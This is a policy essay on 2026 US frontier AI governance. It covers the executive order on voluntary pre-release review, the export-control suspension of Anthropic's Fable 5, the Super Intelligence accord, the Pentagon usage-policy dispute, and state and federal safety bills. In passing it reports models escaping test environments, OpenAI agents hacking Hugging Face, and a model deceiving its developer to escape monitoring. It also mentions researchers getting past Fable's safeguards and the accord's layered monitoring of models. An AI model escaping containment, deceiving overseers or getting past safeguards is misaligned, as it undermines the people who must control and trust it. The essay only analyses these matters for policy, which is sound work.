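Officials shared a draft with company representatives on 19 May and invited executives to watch Trump sign it two days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. An unnamed official blamed a phone call from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead.

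Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump in the final hours. A source told the news site Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. Immediate self-interest doesn't explain this split very well, because the review would have applied first to the most capable models. Those mostly came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the review would probably have delayed these companies before Meta or xAI.

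Trump signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony. It was almost identical to the draft, except that the review window fell from 90 days to 30, according to LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. (Press accounts disagree on whether the draft's 90 days was a minimum or a maximum.)

The cut has a reasonable justification. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the original order, accept that a 90-day review is a real drawback in a fast race, and doubt that government testers could keep up. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so testers could have had to review six models at once.

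The shorter window was an ordinary compromise, since nobody has reported that the companies conceded anything on another matter in return. It also did little about Sacks's objection. The May draft already stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, and the June order repeats the statement, so opponents of the draft won a shorter delay but no extra protection against a licensing system.

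### What the published order offers each side

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The general public may wait longer than 30 days, since the limit only covers the time before the partners get the model.

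The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would apparently fall outside the framework.

The government gets an early look at dangerous models, and developers get promises of confidentiality and some influence over who has early access. But a developer that volunteers a model could be giving the government evidence for restricting it. The order's statement about licensing does not mention export controls, and a model that the NSA designates for its hacking abilities is a strong candidate for them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer has little means of challenging a designation when both the standard and the evidence are classified.

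O'Brien quotes a related warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño called the order a step in the right direction but thought so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

### How export controls forced two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models by other means. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

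The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly got past Fable's safeguards and had it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without their safeguards being bypassed. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed that the model was not uniquely dangerous.

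Officials have not published their evidence, so outsiders can't settle that dispute. Politico reported that the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

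The legal basis for the directive to Anthropic was probably a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Nothing about the directive appeared in the Federal Register.

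The government loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The exemption let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would go only to approved US organisations.

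The news site CyberScoop describes this as an agreement that followed weeks of negotiation and included new safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised to let federal testers examine its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

This is the best-documented exchange in the 2026 talks, because Lutnick's letter both lifted the controls and listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. But the government gave up only a restriction it had imposed 18 days earlier, and some of Anthropic's promises were not new, since government testers had spent weeks probing Fable's safeguards before its launch.

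Customers bore much of the burden but had no part in the talks. At a summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that the US having the power to "turn off the switch" would damage both the economies that depend on US models and the US companies themselves.

### Whether the framework is voluntary

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

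The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had in effect begun to license models. In its view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is more sympathetic to the administration, reached the same conclusion in June 2026.

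A threat can make a developer agree to a framework that leaves it worse off than having no framework. Suppose early review would cost a developer 3 in lost sales and bring it no benefit. It will refuse if it can do so safely. But if it sees a 10% chance that the government will respond by shutting down its model, at a cost of 40, refusing has an expected cost of 4. The developer will then volunteer, so its participation is not evidence that it regards the bargain as fair.

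The administration can reply that it used the controls against one company, for less than three weeks, over a specific security problem. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. The main dispute is therefore about the lack of rules for using the power.

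The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model already in public use. They would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The council also shares the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies will disclose less if disclosure can count against them, which would be a serious problem for a programme meant to learn about dangerous models early.

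### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Nobody has reported which of the companies' suggestions the White House adopted, so it is unclear whether they obtained any exemptions.

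The evidence for the terms of the 2026 talks varies widely:

| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Published order |
| No authority for compulsory licensing | Published order |
| 90-day window in the May draft | Leaks to the press |
| The level of hacking ability that makes a model "covered" | Classified |
| Feedback on the framework from three developers | Press report |
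| Exemption for open-weight models | Unnamed people, in two separate press reports |
| Anthropic's promises when the controls ended | Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's announcement |

The order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

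Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. De Mooy also proposes that a review end in permission to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The published order sets no such default and has no rule for what happens if the government asks for more than 30 days.

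Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If the NSA excused one developer's model and reviewed a similar one from a rival, only the companies and the government would know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework will also have gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

### Leaving out open-weight models

White House officials told companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the framework would not cover open-weight models, including those from China, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Three people familiar with the policy separately told POLITICO the same (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Two sets of sources make the exemption credible,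 but its exact wording is unknown.

Chinese developers appear to benefit most from the exemption. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. In the same month, a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and improperly copying the abilities of US models. The exemption came less than two months before a planned summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, but no source describes it as a concession to China.

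The exemption may change little for Chinese developers such as Moonshot. A Chinese company was never likely to give the NSA its model a month early, and a voluntary framework could not make it do so. Exempting a treaty member similarly changes little if that member would have done nothing anyway. The exemption matters more to US developers of open-weight models, which face government pressure and might otherwise have felt obliged to take part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued publicly against restricting open models.

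Developers of closed models ended up at a disadvantage, because they may have to delay a release while a competitor with an open model does not. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. OpenAI falls into both groups, since it mainly sells closed models but has also released open ones.

The administration has not published its reasons. The fullest defence comes from an outside researcher, Burak Oktenli, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli makes three main arguments:

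- **Release cycle:** A closed developer controls one product that the government can test. Users of an open model soon create thousands of variants, so a test of the original may be out of date within days.
- **Innovation:** Anyone can study an open model and build defences against it, and hospitals or agencies can run it without sending data to a supplier. Large companies could absorb the cost of reviews more easily than small ones.
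- **China:** Slower and more expensive releases in the United States would help Chinese developers.

The first argument shows that one test is not enough, but a test could still be useful. If the original model can already break into hospital networks, testing would reveal that before anyone downloaded it. The point about small companies is stronger, although a lighter review for small developers would deal with it without exempting large ones. The point about China depends on how much a review would delay a release, and for open models any estimate of that delay is at most a guess.

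The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, but Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 from everyone who had downloaded its weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts this but argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the chain. Because the release of weights can't be undone, a check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, but the framework reportedly applies the check only to closed ones.

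The exemption makes a difference only for open models capable enough to meet the NSA's threshold. A defender could argue that open models usually lag behind, which would give security staff months to fix the weaknesses that the best closed models discover. Government evaluators judged one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July they found another comparable to a US model released about six months earlier. But if this lag leaves open models too weak to be dangerous, they will fall below the threshold and need no exemption.

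Oktenli proposes that capability should trigger scrutiny. That principle better supports a single threshold for all models, with different follow-up for open ones, than a blanket exemption.

### The September accord

Pressure for stronger rules grew over the summer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

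The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
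3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The structure resembles financial auditing, and it could catch failures that a company's managers miss or would prefer not to report. But all four layers check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. None defines how much risk is too much or requires a company to delay a dangerous model. A developer could pass its audit with weak controls, as long as they worked as planned. The Seoul commitments at least required companies to set a risk limit and stop when they reached it.

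Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility, arguing that companies can adapt their methods faster than a regulator can rewrite rules. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. That might work against a company that never hired an auditor, but the commission would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach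 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump named three agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the commission.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and announced the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
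|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for a first board committee review |

The dates make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping their commitments. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have little to measure against. It is also unclear what happens if a date is missed. A separate group of senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

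The companies may have hoped that the accord would hold off stricter rules, but Trump already opposed new federal legislation, so they didn't need the accord to win him over. Under the text, lawmakers might still turn the four layers into law later. The accord also doesn't restrict the government. As the Cato Institute points out, it doesn't settle when officials may intervene or what powers they may use. A company that completes all four layers could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

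### Military exceptions to usage policies

The framework and the accord were supposed to add checks on AI developers. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon asked a developer to remove limits that the developer had set.

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Several companies loosened these policies for military customers. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That June, Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept restrictions on designing weapons. In November, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

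The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The companies had an obvious interest in this work, but the policy changes came months before the awards. Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon promised a contract in return for a looser policy.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted to keep the terms in its Pentagon contract that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an ultimatum demanding that Anthropic permit every lawful use.

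Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon made the designation formal in March.

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within a day of the government's move against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress notes. The passages that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI kept control of its technical safeguards and would run the models only on cloud servers. After public criticism, it added a term prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses on classified systems, according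 to an Axios report that February.

OpenAI described its limits in much the same terms as Anthropic did, but Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if they were legal. OpenAI's original clause on weapons forbade only what other rules already restricted, so it added no protection against uses those rules didn't cover. OpenAI responded that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, and that technical safeguards would protect people better than contract wording. If those safeguards can block a request, OpenAI may have more influence in practice than its contract suggests, but outsiders cannot check this because the work is classified.

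In a documented exchange, OpenAI permitted a broad range of military uses, and the Pentagon gave it a contract and accepted some conditions. The deal also left Anthropic with much less bargaining power to hold out for limits, because the Pentagon no longer needed Anthropic's consent once another frontier developer had agreed.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's main argument is that a private company lacks the democratic authority to decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, and the law already restricts surveillance and the use of force. The Pentagon also argues that commanders can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 takes the same approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires that AI for national security operate under "applicable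 laws, government policies, and guidance", with no mention of suppliers' policies.

Anthropic replied that it did not want to direct military operations. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

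Anthropic's argument about reliability is its strongest, because a developer knows how its model fails and can reasonably refuse to sell it for a task it can't do safely. Its argument about surveillance is more open to the Pentagon's objection, since Congress could forbid the practice and has not. But a company that declines to help with something legal is not overruling Congress, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

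It is harder to say what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. The government could have just ended the contract, but the designation also discouraged other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Any developer that wants a similar limit now has to consider losing other customers as well as one contract.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling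 still stood in mid-November.

Just Security reports, without endorsing the view, that some observers suspected the June export controls were a continuation of this fight. However, Amazon's findings gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act, and OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, also had to limit a release that month. The evidence for retaliation is therefore weaker in June than in the Pentagon case.

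In both disputes, though, the government claimed final authority over how people could use a model. LaCasse, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth led the White House faction that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, for fear that foreign adversaries would use them as weapons. A person can consistently want strict limits on adversaries and no limits on the US military except the law, but together these positions leave developers little room to use their own judgment.

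The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which kept control of its safeguards, and to any other company that runs a closed model for the military. The Pentagon would not depend on developers in this way if it used open-weight models, because it could run them on its own computers, where a developer would have no technical means of enforcing a usage policy.

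## Bargains over US state and federal legislation

The US government's disputes with Anthropic concerned powers that officials already held, but new duties for developers require legislation. Anyone can compare a bill's published drafts to see which duties were removed, but it is harder to establish what legislators got in return.

### How California cut its bill

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, got SB 1047 through California's legislature. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause catastrophes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the attorney general sue if one caused harm. Elon Musk defended the bill, according to *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024). Andrew Ng, a former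 Google executive, objected that developers of such a general technology could not know what the law required of them.

Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. That August he dropped a proposed agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This was a documented exchange of amendments for support, but Anthropic had no vote on the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

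Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered even fewer developers. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it drew on a report that emphasised transparency, written by experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard the plan must meet.

Legislators scaled back SB 53 again before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

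One of the most important cuts narrowed the definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. When OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they apparently injured nobody, so the break-in would probably not have counted as a loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

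The committee's analysis does not record any opponent promising to drop its opposition in return. In September 2025 it still listed two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless the bill was amended further, though it noted that some might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after the veto. Wiener probably accepted the cuts partly to secure that signature, but this is an inference.

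### New York's conditional signature

The evidence from New York is much better. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if lawmakers would amend it the following year, a common practice in the state. Hochul set out the changes in a memo and concluded, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The amendments became law in March 2026.

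The table compares successive versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In their final form, both apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Collier, Giblin and colleagues, SB 53 also covered some models below that threshold until the late cuts, and the original RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, before the late cuts | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
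|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the fullest duties | Model cost over $100m to train | Revenue over $100m | Revenue over $500m | Over $100m spent on computing power for training | Revenue over $500m |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10m | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Liability for a dangerous release | For failing to take reasonable care | No general duty of care | No general duty of care | For a release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general duty of care |

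The amendments to the RAISE Act cut its penalties so far that a large company would hardly notice them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual sales for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold. Removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases matters more, because the amended act mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about risk.

The change from spending to revenue also favours companies that spend heavily on training before they have much revenue. Under the original RAISE Act, a start-up that spent $300 million on training before selling anything would have had the full duties. It now has only the basic ones, such as reporting incidents, although its model could be as dangerous as an established rival's.

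Hochul's amendments also added some duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new oversight office that can require further reporting. Large developers must register with the office and help fund it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The memo therefore shows lawmakers accepting weaker penalties and a narrower scope in return for Hochul's signature. It is less clear whether they also got the office in return, because nobody has reported which side asked for it.

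One state can adopt a duty that another has cut. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that in November 2026 California itself proposed safety standards for developers and emergency powers for the state. Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, could stop states from restoring duties in this way.

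### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without offering federal regulation in its place. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

Senate Republicans could lose only three votes, and one doubter was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, announced a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. In this attempted exception trade, Blackburn would have accepted the moratorium in return for exemptions she cared about.

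But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a developer could have challenged a child-safety law as too burdensome. Child-safety advocates rejected the deal. Blackburn withdrew from it the next day, saying the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, a result that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists among the industry's setbacks.

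The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests, and a vote the day before might have been close. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little reason to publicly defend a measure that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The moratorium also had an unusually wide range of opponents because it threatened every kind of state AI law. Child-safety groups, musicians, unions and Republican governors could all oppose it without agreeing on what should replace it. Blackburn's exemptions addressed some of these objections, but anyone worried about catastrophic risk would still have lost state protection with nothing in return.

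### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks safety advocates should offer a better trade. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he proposes a strong but narrow federal law on frontier safety in return for preempting some state AI laws, including some unrelated to frontier safety.

Leicht predicts that public anger about AI will grow but focus on jobs and children. The groups that defeated the moratorium would then pursue their own laws and have little reason to help with frontier safety. If safety advocates attached a testing requirement to a popular child-safety bill, it would be the easiest part to cut when industry objected. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with $100 million from technology investors, could make politicians wary of defending the requirement. Leicht argues that industry also has a reason to settle early, because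 its influence will shrink as the public pays more attention.

Leicht's minimum terms include light testing before release, or some regulation of developers as companies. Copying SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, because advocates already have most of what it provides. In return, advocates would have to stop adding other causes to the safety law, since each addition makes the deal less attractive to industry.

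Industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Broadband Breakfast cites a technology trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions. The cost argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because New York's amendments copied most of California's law.

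In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that contained a version of this trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describe its main terms:

| What states would lose for three years | What the federal government would add |
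|---|---|
| Power to regulate how companies develop AI models | Published safety plans from developers with over $500m in revenue |
| Their own frontier safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois | National standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers, which state attorneys general could enforce |
| California's duty to publish summaries of training data, and part of its watermarking law | Penalties of up to $1m a day, and $100m a year for the federal body that evaluates models |

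States would have kept their power over how people and companies use AI. The federal penalties were also much stronger. A 30-day breach could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

Safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the existing floor on state legislation into a ceiling, and that states had long acted when Congress would not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption as written.

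Steinhauser's test shows the main disagreement with Leicht. The draft would have displaced California's rule on training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Leicht accepts losing some laws of that kind in exchange for the deal. But for a group that also cares about privacy or copyright, the deal would set back its own cause to benefit someone else's.

The three-year limit made the bargain less risky, because state powers would return unless Congress voted to renew the ban. But preemption takes full effect immediately, while federal duties depend on officials writing standards and enforcing them. If the new regulator took two years to begin work, states would have given up three years of power for one year of federal protection.

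Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, later circulated a draft bill that offered less in return for preemption. The draft leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would have displaced the same three state safety laws and prevented state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Developers would have needed outside evaluations, but evaluators could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed the harm of blocking it.

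The draft had better provisions on security and AI-led research than Obernolte and Trahan's. An independent judge would also have protected developers from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But the draft gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

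### What the refusers gained by waiting

The terms offered to safety advocates have so far improved since the November 2026 elections, though Leicht expected them to get worse. In July, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption that would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the bill spared laws protecting minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. On 19 November, Trahan announced a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

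Democrats had won both chambers of Congress by then, and several accidents over the summer had made AI safety more prominent. Leicht had underestimated how much such events could help the cause of frontier safety, but had also predicted that a partisan bill would struggle to become law. The advocates who refused the June draft now have better proposals to support, but no federal safety law has passed.

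Trahan may also have lost Obernolte as a partner because of the revision. He led the bill with her in July but is not formally on the new version, although she says they are still talking. He may have supported the safety duties only in exchange for preemption, but that is an inference from the order of events.

The new wording does not settle how to decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is far shorter than California's. If a federal law had a longer deadline than New York's but a broader definition of an incident, a developer could argue that New York's rule was weaker overall and no longer applied.

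### OpenAI's request for a safe harbour

A safe harbour can spare a company from a state's rules without preemption. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom for one. He wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they followed established international and federal frameworks, such as the EU's Code of Practice and testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models.

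Lehane argued that this would spare companies duplicate work, and that a state could not test for national security risks because the tests require classified information. The second argument is correct about testing, but SB 53 required developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It did not require California to test models, and a federal test would not provide the published plans or the incident reports.

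Nomads Vagabonds' *The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025) accuses OpenAI of presenting a request for substitution, which would replace California's rules, as harmonisation. Harmonisation would reduce paperwork and leave California free to enforce its own rules. The essay also points out that under the Code companies mainly give information to regulators and customers, whereas SB 53 requires publication. Its complaint that the Code is voluntary is weaker, because the Code is a way to comply with binding EU law. But California cannot enforce that law, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

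OpenAI also offered California very little in exchange. It had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to federal testing, so it would have received the safe harbour for things it was doing anyway.

A much narrower safe harbour became law. California can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. In New York, such rules must set equivalent or stricter reporting standards or aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer must tell the state it is choosing this route, and breaking the federal rule then also violates the RAISE Act. New York therefore keeps its power to enforce, which answers the essay's main objection to safe harbours. Neither state accepted the Code as a substitute, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's letter led to the narrower provision.

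### Liability protection for certified developers

A safe harbour can also protect a developer from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt into oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. These bodies would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model could not win damages from its developer under tort law, which covers most civil claims for injury or loss. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

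Both sides of this exchange would be explicit, and a developer that disliked the terms could stay under ordinary liability law. Ball also expects competing private bodies to adapt faster than a single regulator. These bodies would oversee whole companies, which avoids a weakness of compute thresholds. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed an early generation of reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier.

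The people who lose their right to sue would not take part in the bargain. Suppose misuse of a model does $100 million of harm a year, and courts make the developer pay for $30 million of it. Certification would cost the developer $12 million and reduce the harm to $80 million. The developer would save $18 million because it would no longer pay damages, and the combined cost of harm and certification would fall from $100 million to $92 million. But victims would bear $80 million of losses instead of $70 million, unless they could recover money from the people who misused the model.

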